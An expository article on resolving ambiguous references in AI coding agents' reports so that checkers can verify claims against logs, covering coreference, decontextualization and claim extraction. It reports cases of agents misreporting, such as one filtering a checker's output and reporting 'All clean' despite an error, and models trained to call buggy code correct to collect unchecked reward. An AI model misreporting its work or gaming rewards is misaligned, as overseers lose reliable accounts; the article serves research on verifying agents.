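# Resolving ambiguous references in AI agent reports to files, commands and log entries

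## Agent reports, logs and the problem of reference

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools to read files, run commands and edit code, and it gets back the output of each step. When it finishes, it usually writes its user a message, called an agent report, about what it did and what resulted. The report contains many short phrases such as "the config", "that test" or "the earlier error". Resolving these references means working out which file, test, command run or error each phrase refers to. An artifact is anything a report can refer to in this way, and a referring phrase is the wording used to refer to it.

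Ambiguous references cause the most trouble when a program reads the report. A developer who asked for the work can often guess which config file the agent meant. A checker, the program or model that compares the report with the record of the work, has to choose one file before comparing. If it chooses the wrong one, it may wrongly accept or reject the agent's statement.

### What an agent leaves behind

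A finished session leaves a log, a changed environment and a report.

The log is the sequence of the agent's tool calls and their outputs, and the agent does not write it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of 5,851 sessions of real developers working with coding agents, points out that the scaffold (the software that runs the model and executes its calls) records each call as the agent makes it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool for auditing sessions that records messages, tool calls and results, timing, and references to files and other outputs. The tool links each command to its output with a shared identifier. Reviewers can then tell which result belongs to which run, even when the same command may appear many times in a log.

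A summary of the session cannot replace the log. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a summary can differ from what actually ran, so that a score computed from it credits work the agent never did. Even the full log is not entirely independent of the agent, because the agent chooses the commands. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that filtered a code-checking tool's output down to the lines containing "Checked" and then reported "All clean." The remaining line showed that the check had run but not whether it had found any errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

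The environment is whatever the agent worked on, such as files, branches and running services, in the state the agent left it. A checker can inspect that state directly or rerun a test on it. The checker may also need to know about earlier states, because a test result applies only to the code as it was during that run. In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) stores a fingerprint of every workspace file after each call, so a verifier can tell which version of the code a given run examined.

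The report is the only one of the three that the agent composes, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that it mentions about one action in eleven. They also found that the further an agent's work departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. A phrase in a report may therefore refer to a step that the agent planned but never carried out, in which case the log has no entry for it.

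### From report to verdict

A checker usually begins by breaking the report into claims, which are single statements it can check. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* includes instructions for a model to do this. The model collects statements about what the agent did, what it verified and what works, from a bare "Done." to ticked checkboxes and reported measurements, and leaves out honest hedges, questions and plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used a model to extract claims, 20,641 in total. About 63% were about actions, 32% about outcomes (such as "all tests pass") and 5% about non-actions, for which they give the example "I did not modify the config".

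Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector, which identifies the claims in a complete report and compares them with the record of everything before it. It returns a judgment on each claim, with evidence and reasons. To be labeled "faithful", a claim needs support for its scope, its conditions and the state of the work it describes. A claim is labeled "unfaithful" only if there is counterevidence or it goes beyond what the record establishes. Their human annotators left a claim unresolved when the evidence was missing. Below, a checker's verdict on a claim is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecided".

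*MCAIR* (2026) makes a coarser comparison based on two yes-or-no judgments, whether the agent completed the task and whether its final report claims completion. It calls a report unfaithful when the report claims more than the agent achieved. This requires hardly any reference resolution, since the only thing to identify is the task. But the method cannot detect misdescribed steps in a report on a task that succeeded. More than a third of the reports that Yang and colleagues sampled contained an unfaithful claim, and many of these claims appeared alongside genuine edits and passing checks. To find such claims, a checker has to examine each statement in the report, which requires knowing what the statement refers to.

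The verdicts may go to a developer deciding whether to accept the work, and they may also be used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Researchers call the rewards verifiable when a program can do the scoring.

Ghosh gives a worked example in which part of the reward depends on whether the report is true. The agent has to implement a small library for ordering version numbers. One of the 17 visible tests fails for every correct implementation, so the honest report is that the tests failed. The report must include a line beginning with "Tests:" that gives the command and outcome (passed or failed) of the last test run on the final code. A verifier compares this line with the recorded exit code and output, and reruns the tests' assertions itself.

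The format avoids the reference problem because the instruction fixes in advance which run the line is about. However, Ghosh notes that the verifier checks only these structured lines and ignores every other claim in the report. This is a problem if confident statements are rewarded without being checked. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether programs were correct. The models received a fixed reward for answering "correct", with no check, but were rewarded for "buggy" only if they supplied an input on which the program failed. When the expected reward for attempting such a counterexample fell well below the guaranteed reward for "correct", training taught the models to call buggy programs correct.

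*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) bases its reward for free prose on counts of claims, though it covers general factual writing and uses no agent logs. If a response makes T claims and evidence supports F of them, the main term of the reward is F/(T+1), where the added 1 avoids division by zero. Other terms reward detail and relevance. Agent reports seem to need similar terms because, as Yang and colleagues observe, rewarding only the absence of false claims favors leaving things out.

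If a count of this kind were used to reward agent reports, every mistaken verdict would directly affect the reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes two kinds of error in rewards based on software tests. When a wrong solution passes, training reinforces incorrect behavior, and when a correct solution fails, training penalizes correct behavior. In reports, the equivalent errors are false credit, where the checker marks a false claim as supported, and false penalty, where it marks a true claim as contradicted or unsupported. A checker can make either error by looking at the wrong log entry, even if it reads that entry correctly.

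### An example session

The following session is invented. Each test name consists of the file, a double colon, and the test function inside that file.

| Log entry | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | read `config/app.yaml` | contents of the file |
| L2 | ran `tests/test_auth.py::test_login` | failed: ConnectionError on port 5433 |
| L3 | edited `config/test.yaml` | port changed from 5433 to 5432 |
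| L4 | reran `test_login` | passed |
| L5 | ran the whole test suite | 41 passed; `tests/test_billing.py::test_invoice` failed with a TimeoutError |
| L6 | edited `billing/client.py` | timeout raised from 5 to 30 seconds |
| L7 | reran `test_invoice` | failed with the same TimeoutError |

Suppose the agent then writes one of two reports.

**Report A:** "The auth test was failing because the config had the wrong port. I fixed the config, and that test now passes."

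**Report B:** "The billing test was timing out, so I raised the client's timeout. That test now passes."

Both reports end with essentially the same claim about "that test". The claim is true in Report A, where "that test" is `test_login`, which passed at L4, but false in Report B, where it is `test_invoice`, which failed again at L7. The rest of Report B is accurate, since the billing test did time out and the agent did raise the timeout. A checker that took "that test" in Report B to mean `test_login` would find a passing run and wrongly accept the claim.

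The checker could make the opposite mistake with "the config" in Report A. In the log, the agent edited `config/test.yaml` and only read `config/app.yaml`. If the checker matches the phrase to `config/app.yaml`, it finds no edit and penalizes a true claim.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Research on language has separate names for three operations that a checker might perform on a sentence like "that test now passes", which differ in their inputs and outputs.

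| Task | Takes in | Gives out for Report A | Gives out for Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference resolution | the text of the report | "that test" goes with "The auth test" | "That test" goes with "The billing test" |
| Decontextualization | the claim and the text before it | "The auth test now passes." | "The billing test now passes." |
| Entity linking | the phrase in its context and a list of artifacts | `tests/test_auth.py::test_login` | `tests/test_billing.py::test_invoice` |

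Coreference resolution is the task of finding which phrases in a text refer to the same thing. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that a reader builds a mental model of the things a text mentions, and that two phrases corefer when they refer to the same item in that model. The output is a set of groups of coreferring phrases. In Report A, "The auth test" and "that test" form one group, and the two occurrences of "the config" form another. A program doesn't need the log to form these groups, so it could produce them even for a session that never took place.

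Decontextualization rewrites a claim so that it keeps its meaning when read alone. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines it for a sentence *s* in a context *c*, the sentences that precede *s*. A rewritten sentence *s′* is valid if a reader can interpret it without any context and if it is then true under exactly the same conditions as *s* was in *c*. Replacing "that test" with "The auth test" applies coreference resolution, but rewriting often requires more. Report B mentions "the client's timeout", and no earlier phrase in the report corefers with "the client". A reader infers from the talk of billing that this is the billing client, and a good rewrite adds "billing". Choi and colleagues call this kind of insertion bridging.

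Their definition also leaves in place expressions that depend on when the writer is writing, such as "thus far", on the assumption that the time of writing carries over. So "now" stays in "The auth test now passes", and the checker still has to decide which moment in the log it refers to. L2 and L4 are runs of the same test with opposite results, and only L4 came after the fix.

Entity linking matches a phrase to one entry in a list of known things, or to none. Jurafsky and Martin treat it as a step beyond coreference, because a reader who knows that several phrases refer to the same "Washington" must still decide whether it is the state, the capital or the president. The list is usually Wikipedia, with one page per entity, but they also mention catalogs of genes, and any list can be used. For an agent report, the list consists of the session's files, tests, command runs, errors and other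 artifacts. The entries a phrase could refer to are its candidates, the entry it does refer to is its referent, and the checker's choice among the candidates is a link.

Linking a claim to a log entry always requires inference, however reliable the log. Kim and colleagues' tool uses a fixed procedure to extract the records, then a model to propose connections between claims and evidence. They regard the records as able to stand on their own and the connections as interpretation. In the example session, the log records that L3 changed `config/test.yaml`, but reading "the config" as `config/test.yaml` is a judgment about what the agent meant.

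Simple rules for making this judgment soon fail. When a claim names a path or command, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich match it to the first log entry whose target contains that string, and they pass claims that their rules cannot match to a model. Applied to the bare word "config", the rule would match L1, which refers to the wrong file. Choosing the most recent candidate also fails. The last test in the log is `test_invoice` at L7, so that rule would mark the true ending of Report A as false.

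Success at one of the three tasks does not guarantee success at the others. In both reports, coreference resolution links "that test" back to "the auth test" or "the billing test", and the file names then show which file is meant. It doesn't help with "the config" in Report A, because the two mentions corefer but neither identifies a file. That reference can be resolved from the log, since the agent claims to have fixed a port in a config and only one config had its port edited.

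That last piece of reasoning needs care because it involves choosing the referent by looking for an artifact that fits the claim. This leads to the right file for "the config", but a reader who applies it to the end of Report B will look for a test that now passes, find `test_login`, and mark a false claim as supported.

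## Which phrases in a report refer to the same thing

A checker can often use the report's wording to narrow down which artifact a claim refers to, before looking for one that fits the claim. This works whether or not the claim is true. In Report A, the words "The auth test" rule out the billing test, whatever the result of either test. How much the wording helps depends on the kind of phrase.

### Kinds of referring phrase

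The examples below are invented, and most of them use the session above.

| Kind of phrase | Example | Typical error by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | "I edited the client and reran the billing test. It still fails." | takes "it" to mean the client |
| Demonstrative | "That test now passes." | takes the last test in the log instead of the one under discussion |
| Definite description | "I fixed the config." | picks `config/app.yaml`, which the agent only read |
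| Partial name | "I moved the function to `utils.py`", when several files have that name | inspects the first match |
| Set | "The failing tests now pass." | checks one test and ignores the others |
| Reference to an event | "The fix works." | picks the wrong edit, or a file instead of an edit |
| Implied referent | "I opened the config. The port was wrong." | finds no earlier mention of a port and takes one from an unrelated error message |
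| Omitted object | "Fixed." | skips the claim, or applies it to the whole task |

The members of a set can depend on the time the agent means. "The failing tests now pass" is contradictory if read literally, so the agent must mean tests that failed earlier, and the checker has to decide how much earlier. If it counts every failure in the session, the set contains `test_login` and `test_invoice`, and the claim is false. The claim is true if the checker counts only failures from before the port was corrected, because the set then contains only `test_login`.

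"The fix" refers to a change to a file, but the session has two candidates, L3 and L6. "The fix works" is true only of the L3 edit. Calling the L6 edit a fix also implies that it solved the problem.

For the last two kinds in the table, a checker has no earlier phrase to match. A reader connects "the port" to "the config" by knowing that config files contain port settings, which is the bridging that Choi and colleagues described. "Fixed." omits its object, which may come from a heading, the previous list item or the user's original request.

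### What "the config" takes for granted

Philosophers call phrases of the form "the X" definite descriptions. Bertrand Russell proposed in 1905 that "The F is G" makes several statements at once. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, following Stephen Neale, they are that there is an F, that at most one thing is F, and that everything that is F is G. In logical notation:

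∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx)

"The F is G" means that something is F, nothing else is F, and that thing is G. Neale's wording, "everything that is F", also covers plurals. "The failing tests now pass" then means that there are such tests and all of them pass, so checking only one of them does not verify the claim.

If Russell's analysis is taken literally, "the config had the wrong port" is false in the example session, because the session contains two config files. Few readers would interpret Report A that way. PhilPapers' *incompleteness of descriptions* explains that people commonly say "the F" when there are many Fs, and that some theorists respond that the context supplies the rest of the description. On that view, "the config" in Report A means something like "the config that the auth test uses". A checker should therefore look for a unique match among the artifacts relevant at that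 point in the report, not in the whole repository.

P. F. Strawson objected to Russell in 1950 that a speaker who says "the F" presupposes, rather than asserts, that there is exactly one F. As Ramachandran (2008) explains in *Descriptions and Presuppositions*, Russell treats the existence of a unique F as part of what the sentence affirms, so the sentence is false if there isn't one, while Strawson holds that the sentence then fails to express anything true or false. A checker who follows Russell would therefore mark such a sentence "contradicted", and one who follows Strawson would mark it "undecided".

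Negating a sentence usually leaves its presuppositions in place. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave "I did not modify the config" as an example of a non-action, and that sentence still presupposes one particular config. In the example session, the claim is true of `config/app.yaml` but false of `config/test.yaml`.

Irene Heim's 1982 dissertation replaced uniqueness with familiarity. In Heim's account, an indefinite phrase such as "a config file" introduces a new item into the conversation, while a definite phrase such as "the config file" must refer to an item already there. Partee (2015) credits the dissertation with the idea that a sentence's meaning is the change it makes to the context. An indefinite under negation introduces no item, so after "I didn't add a test", a later "the test" must refer to some other test. Craige Roberts likewise argues that Russell's uniqueness is too strong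 for pronouns and definites, and that both depend on items the discourse has introduced.

Familiarity explains the use of "the" in agent reports better than uniqueness does, and it also shows why the reports confuse readers. Report A uses "the config" without mentioning a config earlier. The agent knows the file only from the log in its context, and the user may never have opened that log.

When two artifacts fit "the X", a checker should first use context to narrow the candidates. If two remain and they give different results, it should return "undecided", because the agent may well have meant one of them in particular.

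A phrase is harder to resolve when nothing in the records matches it. Suppose an agent reports "The regression test passes", and neither the log nor the repository contains a regression test. On Strawson's view the sentence is neither true nor false, but marking it "undecided" would ignore that the agent has led the user to believe in a test that doesn't exist. Strawson's view also faces what Ramachandran calls apparently straightforward counterexamples. It is better to check the presupposition, "there is a regression test", as a separate claim. If there were such a test, it would appear in the repository or the log, so the checker can mark the claim as contradicted. "Undecided" is still the right verdict if the records are incomplete, or if the agent may have used an unusual name for a test that does exist.

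### Resolving coreference step by step

Coreference programs go through a text and classify each phrase as referring to an earlier item or introducing a new one, which is close to what Heim described.

The program first detects the phrases that might refer to something. In Report A these are "The auth test", "the config", "the wrong port", "I", "the config" again, and "that test". It then scores each phrase against every earlier phrase as a possible antecedent, the phrase it refers back to. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, use a baseline system adapted from a 2017 model by Lee and colleagues. This model combines detection and scoring by considering every stretch of words up to a maximum length. For a phrase *i* and an earlier phrase *j*, Lee and colleagues' score is:

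s(i, j) = m(i) + m(j) + a(i, j)

s(i, new) = 0

Here *m* measures how likely a stretch of words is to be a referring phrase at all, and *a* measures how well *j* suits *i* as an antecedent. A neural network learns both from texts in which people have marked the coreferring phrases. The program converts the scores into probabilities:

P(j | i) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

The sum runs over "new" and all the earlier phrases. The scores below for "that test" in Report A are made up, with *m* set to 1 for every phrase.

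| Possible antecedent | a | s | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The auth test" | 1 | 3 | 94% |
| "the config" (each mention) | −4 | −2 | 0.6% |
| "the wrong port" | −5 | −3 | 0.2% |
| "I" | −6 | −4 | 0.1% |
| new | – | 0 | 4.7% |

The program chooses the most probable option, which here is "The auth test". If every earlier phrase had scored below zero, it would have chosen "new", which is the correct choice for the first mention of anything. Finally, the program groups linked phrases into clusters. If a third phrase links to "that test", it goes in the same cluster as "The auth test", so one wrong link can merge two clusters.

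Applying the same steps to Report B should link "That test" to "The billing test", because the other earlier phrases, such as "the client's timeout", do not refer to tests.

By contrast, the rule of choosing the most recently run test leads a reader to wrongly reject the end of Report A. It gives the right answer for Report B only because that report happens to be about the last test the agent ran.

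Choosing the most recently mentioned test works for both reports, but it fails for a report such as "The auth test was failing before I got to the billing test. I corrected the port, and that test now passes." The billing test is mentioned last, but the port was part of the auth problem, so "that test" means the auth test. Heusinger (1997) argues that definite phrases depend on salience, meaning how prominent an item is at that moment, and models salience with functions that choose one element from each nonempty set. Choosing the most recently mentioned element is one such function. A trained scorer can weigh recency against other evidence, such as the mention of the port.

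### Measuring the result

The usual measure of a coreference program is CoNLL F1, which compares its clusters with those of human annotators. It is the unweighted mean of three F1 scores, called MUC, B³ and CEAF-e. Each F1 score combines precision P, the share of the program's output that is right, with recall R, the share of the right answer that the program found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

MUC counts the links needed to connect the phrases in each cluster, which is n − 1 for a cluster of n phrases. For each phrase, B³ compares the program's cluster with the true one. CEAF-e matches each of the program's clusters with at most one true cluster and scores each pair as twice the number of shared phrases divided by the total size of the two clusters.

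Suppose the agent had sent Reports A and B as a single message. That message would contain four phrases about tests, which form two true clusters, one for each test. Ignoring all other phrases, a program that wrongly put these four in one cluster would score as follows.

| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUC | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| B³ | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| CEAF-e | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.44 |
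| CoNLL F1 | | | 0.64 |

For MUC, the merged cluster implies three links, and one of them is wrong. For B³, only half of the phrases in each phrase's cluster belong with it. For CEAF-e, the merged cluster can match only one true cluster, which gives a score of 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 2/3. Dividing this score by the number of clusters the program produced (one) gives a precision of 2/3, and dividing it by the number of true clusters (two) gives a recall of 1/3.

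The program scores 0.64 even though its output can't distinguish the true claim about the auth test from the false one about the billing test. Conversely, a mistake about "I" lowers the score as much as a comparable mistake about "that test" but is unlikely to change a verdict. CoNLL F1 is therefore only a rough guide to how useful a program is for checking reports.

### Language models against specialized systems

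The best multilingual comparison comes from the shared tasks of CRAC, a workshop on reference and coreference. In a shared task, teams run their systems on the same test data. The 2025 edition covered 22 datasets in 17 languages. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, which covered 27 datasets in 19 languages. The scores below are average CoNLL F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

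| System | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best specialized system | 75.84 | 77.11 |
| Best fine-tuned language model | 62.96 | 74.32 |
| Best language model given only a prompt with examples | 61.74 | 46.19 |
| Baseline | 56.01 | 54.54 |

CorPipe, a specialized system that scores phrases and links directly, won in both 2025 and 2026. The language models instead generate a copy of the text with coreference tags added. The data changed between editions, so the margin over the baseline is a fairer comparison than the raw scores. The best language model beat the baseline by 12% in 2025 and by 36% in 2026, while CorPipe's margin rose from 35% to 41%.

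The fall in the third row reflects a change of entrants. The best prompted model in 2025 was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The only prompted entry in 2026 used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with up to three examples per dataset. None of the 2026 entries used that year's strongest models, so the results are weak evidence of how well those models would do.

Scores also depend on how closely a system follows each dataset's conventions. Porada (2025) found in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* that benchmarks use competing definitions of coreference and rank the same models differently. The winning language model in 2026, described in *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau, 2026), had extra training on each dataset to handle these differences. A prompted model has to infer the conventions from a few examples, so a low score does not necessarily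 mean that it misreads the text. But Porada also found that language models often fail to generalize as a person would when the context changes slightly.

For reports in English, the results on the English datasets are more relevant than the average. On GUM, a collection of varied English texts, CorPipe scored 77.4 and Bourgois and colleagues' model scored 76.9. On LitBank, a collection of fiction, they scored 85.3 and 85.4. A fine-tuned language model can therefore match the best specialized system on some English text, but these results don't show how well either would do on agent reports.

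Systems with similar overall scores performed differently on long documents. Novák and colleagues measured the distance in words between the first and last mention of each entity, and compared scores as this distance grew. The scores of CorPipe and the winning language model did not drop much. Another fine-tuned language model scored within half a point of the winner overall, but its score dropped by roughly 15 points on the documents with the longest distances.

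Language models can merge unrelated entities because of how they number clusters. Bourgois and colleagues have their model annotate a few sentences at a time, with only a limited stretch of the annotated text in view. If entity 2 last appeared before that stretch, the model may reuse the number 2 for a new entity. Renumbering the visible entities at each step raised the average score by 0.40 points in their development tests. Most agent reports are probably short enough to fit in view at once, but the problem could recur when a phrase such as "the earlier error" refers to a message from much earlier in a long session.

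The shared tasks leave out several kinds of phrase that matter in agent reports. They cover only cases where two phrases refer to the same thing, which excludes bridging, such as the link from "the config" to "the port". Only some of the datasets mark references to events. Omitted subjects and objects are part of the task, but mainly in languages such as Spanish and Czech, where verb endings often make a pronoun unnecessary. In the English test data for 2025, no omission referred back to anything, so those scores don't measure how well a system resolves what is missing from a report like "Fixed."

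### What studies of software text add

The 2026 SOMD shared task on coreference required systems to group mentions of the same program across many scientific articles, such as "SPSS" and "Statistical Package for the Social Sciences". The best system, described in *Semantic Centroids and Hierarchical Density-Based Clustering for Cross-Document Software Coreference Resolution* (Matela and Krüger, 2026), reached CoNLL F1 scores of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.96 on the three subtasks.

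These scores are much higher than CRAC's because the task is easier. In *Do Lexical and Contextual Coreference Resolution Systems Degrade Differently under Mention Noise?*, Alkan, Grezes and colleagues (2026) found that each program appeared under only 1.14 different names on average. Comparing only the spelling of the names scored 0.94 to 0.95. In a separate experiment on the training data, when they replaced every name with that of another program, the spelling method's score fell from 0.70 to 0.18, and the score of a method that also used the surrounding text fell from 0.82 to 0.19.

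Matching by spelling should work similarly well for full paths and unusual function names in agent reports. It won't work for "utils.py" in a repository with several files of that name. Matela and Krüger observe that in their task a program may have several names but each name identifies at most one program. That assumption fails when a partial file name matches several files, and it fails even more often for phrases like "that test" or "the fix".

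Research on software requirements, the documents that specify what a program must do, has dealt with ambiguous pronouns for longer. *Replication in Requirements Engineering* (2023) defines an ambiguous pronoun as one that can refer to more than one preceding noun phrase. In *TAPHSIR*, Ezzini, Arora and colleagues (2022) had two trained annotators interpret 737 pronouns from 22 industrial specifications. Of these, 342 (about 46%) were classed as ambiguous. In about 87% of the ambiguous cases, the two annotators had settled on different interpretations without either noticing any ambiguity.

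Because of that finding, test data for a checker need at least two independent readings of each phrase. An annotator who feels sure what "it" means in a report may still disagree with the next annotator. The finding also suggests that a checker's own confidence is weak evidence that a phrase is clear.

Ezzini and colleagues built separate components to detect ambiguous pronouns and to resolve them. The detector found every ambiguous pronoun, but about 40% of its warnings were false alarms. The resolver was right about 96% of the time. Soon afterwards, in *ChatGPT*, Sridhara, Ranjani H.G. and Mazumdar (2023) gave the chatbot ten requirements from the same line of research, and its interpretation matched the human experts' in all ten. Ten examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result shows that a general language model could do this task without special training by early 2023.

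*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that detects ambiguity by translating each requirement into formal logic five times and using a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, to test whether the translations agree. The system flagged 12 of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine, and none after it had clarified the wording. The ambiguities were not specifically about pronouns. One was whether a flow rate of exactly 200 mL/min belonged to the range below it or the range above. A checker could apply the same method to referring phrases by resolving each phrase several times and treating disagreement as a sign of ambiguity, but it would miss a phrase that the model misreads the same way every time.

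## Rewriting a claim so that it stands alone

A checker that verifies claims one at a time usually separates each claim from the sentences around it. The last sentence of Report B is "That test now passes". Read alone, "That test" could mean `test_login`, which passed at L4. Coreference resolution has already grouped "That test" with "The billing test". Decontextualization adds that result to the claim, so the next program doesn't need the rest of the report.

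### What a rewrite has to preserve

Choi and colleagues' definition requires a rewrite to be true under the same conditions as the original sentence, but not to preserve implicatures, which are things a speaker suggests without stating. In their example, Susan asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup, and Jon replies that the team's best result so far was reaching the 2018 final. Jon's reply suggests that Croatia has never won, but a rewrite only has to preserve the statement about the final.

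Suppose Report B had ended "I raised the client's timeout and reran the billing test." Most readers would conclude that the test passed. Everything the sentence states is true, so a valid rewrite is also true, and a checker that sees only the rewrite will accept a misleading report. The checker has to look separately for what the original sentence implies.

Choi and colleagues had annotators rewrite Wikipedia sentences by replacing pronouns and vague noun phrases, completing partial names, deleting connectives such as "therefore", and adding modifiers that the context implied. The annotators could also add background to help the reader, and did so in about 10% of a sample of 200 sentences. A checker should avoid adding background, because each addition gives it another fact to verify.

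About 60% of the training sentences could be edited to stand alone, and 31% already did. The annotators marked the other 9% as infeasible to rewrite, often because the sentence was part of a narrative or relied heavily on the sentences just before it. Agent reports tend to be narrative, so the infeasible share may be higher for them. In a pilot study, news and fiction were harder to rewrite than encyclopedia text, and technical Wikipedia articles were harder than those on popular subjects. Annotators also produced different valid rewrites of the same sentence, so comparing a rewrite with a single reference rewrite is a poor test of its quality.

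### Enough detail and no more

Choi and colleagues asked for small edits but gave no rule for choosing among them. Gunjal and Durrett (2024) proposed one in *Molecular Facts*. Fact-checking systems at the time commonly split a text into atomic facts, each with one piece of information, and checked each fact separately. Splitting can remove context that a fact needs. In Gunjal and Durrett's example, a model's text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson includes the claim that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Out of context, evidence about someone else with the same name can make the claim look true.

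Gunjal and Durrett called a claim a molecular fact if it meets two criteria. Decontextuality is essentially the definition by Choi and colleagues: the claim must identify its people, events and circumstances uniquely when read alone. Minimality means adding as little as possible to achieve this. If *M* is the set of adequate rewrites and *E(m)* is the set of documents that fully support rewrite *m*, the best rewrite is:

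m* = argmax |E(m)|, for m in M

The two criteria conflict because the evidence has to confirm every detail added to exclude the wrong referent. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough to exclude the wrong person. If the rewrite also gives her birthdate and club, a document that confirms the main claim but omits her birthdate no longer fully supports the rewrite. A checker may then reject a true claim because of a detail the rewriter added.

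Gunjal and Durrett measured both kinds of failure in claims rewritten by GPT-4 Turbo. To study excess detail, they took 812 claims from ChatGPT responses and looked for rewrites that had added a second fact. They then generated articles that supported the original claim but left out the added fact. Needless additions changed the verdict for 1.7% of the dataset with the cautious prompt from SAFE, an earlier fact-checking system, and for 9.6% with a simpler prompt.

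To study missing detail, the researchers used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on a document about the right person. The last three columns below are based on the researchers' reading of 25 claims.

| Form of the claim | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims | Minimal | Too much added | Still ambiguous |
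|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | 68.7% | 22.4% | – | – | – |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 38.8% | 52% | 24% | 24% |

Their method first asks the model whether it knows of several people with the same name, and which attribute would tell them apart. It did best on unsupported claims, which risk being wrongly judged as supported, but it still got most of them wrong. These accuracy figures come from 2024 models, though the conflict between the criteria does not depend on the model.

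When a claim is checked against a log, a full identifier helps it stand alone while adding little to verify. The path `config/test.yaml` identifies one file, and the log entry for an edit to that file normally includes the path. A description such as "the config that sets the database port for the tests" identifies the same file but adds a claim about what the file does. A path loses this advantage if the rewriter chooses the wrong one.

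### How Claimify deals with ambiguity

The molecular-facts method always returns a rewrite, and it uses the model's general knowledge to determine what is ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) criticized both choices in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. Their system, Claimify, takes a question and an answer, and extracts claims only when it can determine an interpretation from the text. For an agent report, the user's request would replace the question.

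Claimify first splits the answer into sentences and gives each one a context of neighboring sentences, whose number is adjustable, and any headings above it. In the selection stage, a language model removes anything unverifiable. From a sentence about "mind blowing speeds — up to 600 rotations per second", it keeps only the number. If nothing verifiable is left, Claimify drops the sentence.

In the disambiguation stage, the model looks for two types of ambiguity. Referential ambiguity is uncertainty about what a word or phrase refers to. For example, "They", "the policy" and "next year" are all ambiguous in "They will update the policy next year". Structural ambiguity comes from the grammar. If an agent writes "I updated the client and the config with the new timeout and port", it may have changed both settings in both files or one setting in each.

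For each ambiguity, the model judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on one interpretation, given the question and the context. If they would, it rewrites the sentence to state that interpretation. If any ambiguity fails this test, Claimify labels the whole sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if other parts are clear.

"That test" in Report B passes easily, because the report mentions only one test. Whether "the config" in Report A passes depends on what the readers can see. From the report alone, they would agree that some config had the wrong port but couldn't name the file. If they also had the log, most would choose `config/test.yaml`. A checker therefore has to decide whether the log counts as context.

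Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how accurately the model detects ambiguity, and they list this as future work. The trained annotators in Ezzini and colleagues' study often missed ambiguous pronouns, and a model may miss them too.

Claimify's decomposition stage splits the clarified sentence into separate claims and usually puts inferred words in brackets. If the question is about celebrities' views on the Middle East and the answer includes "John has called for peace", Claimify may return "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." The bracketed words are less reliable than what the writer stated.

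Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot. The source text, read with its context, implied 99.0% of Claimify's claims, 99.2% of those from VeriScore, an earlier extraction method, and 89.1% and 96.6% of those from two other methods. However, VeriScore's claims covered only 56% of the verifiable pieces of information in the answers, while Claimify's covered 88%.

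Long bulleted lists were a weakness, because a context of only a few preceding sentences can leave out the line that introduces the list. In an agent report, the item "Error handling in the client" describes finished work under the heading "Changes made" but unfinished work under "Not done yet". A checker should always include the heading in the context.

### Judging a rewrite by its effect on the verdict

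Readers can't easily tell from a claim alone whether it has enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", which looks complete but omits that the source was about a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker who found that Smith opposes regulation of AI might reject the claim. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount looks incomplete, but only one court fits. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore measure whether the missing context would change the checker's verdict.

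A model first writes *C_max*, a version of claim *C* that includes as much context as possible and implies *C*. The system retrieves evidence for each version separately and checks the version against that evidence. If the evidence for *C* supports *C*, the system also checks whether the same evidence supports *C_max*. There are seven possible results, and their shares are for Claimify with evidence from Google Search.

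| | Result | Desirable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *C* lacks no context, so the two versions are identical | yes | 16.3% |
| 2 | Both versions have support, and the evidence for *C* also supports *C_max* | yes | 47.6% |
| 3 | Both versions have support, but the evidence for *C* does not support *C_max* | no | 7.9% |
| 4 | Only *C* has support from its own evidence, but that evidence also supports *C_max* | yes | 5.8% |
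| 5 | Only *C* has support, and its evidence does not support *C_max* | no | 6.5% |
| 6 | Only *C_max* has support | no | 5.0% |
| 7 | Neither version has support | yes | 10.8% |

Result 3 is undesirable because the verdict is correct but is based on the wrong evidence. In Result 4, the shorter claim led to evidence that the longer one missed, which is desirable.

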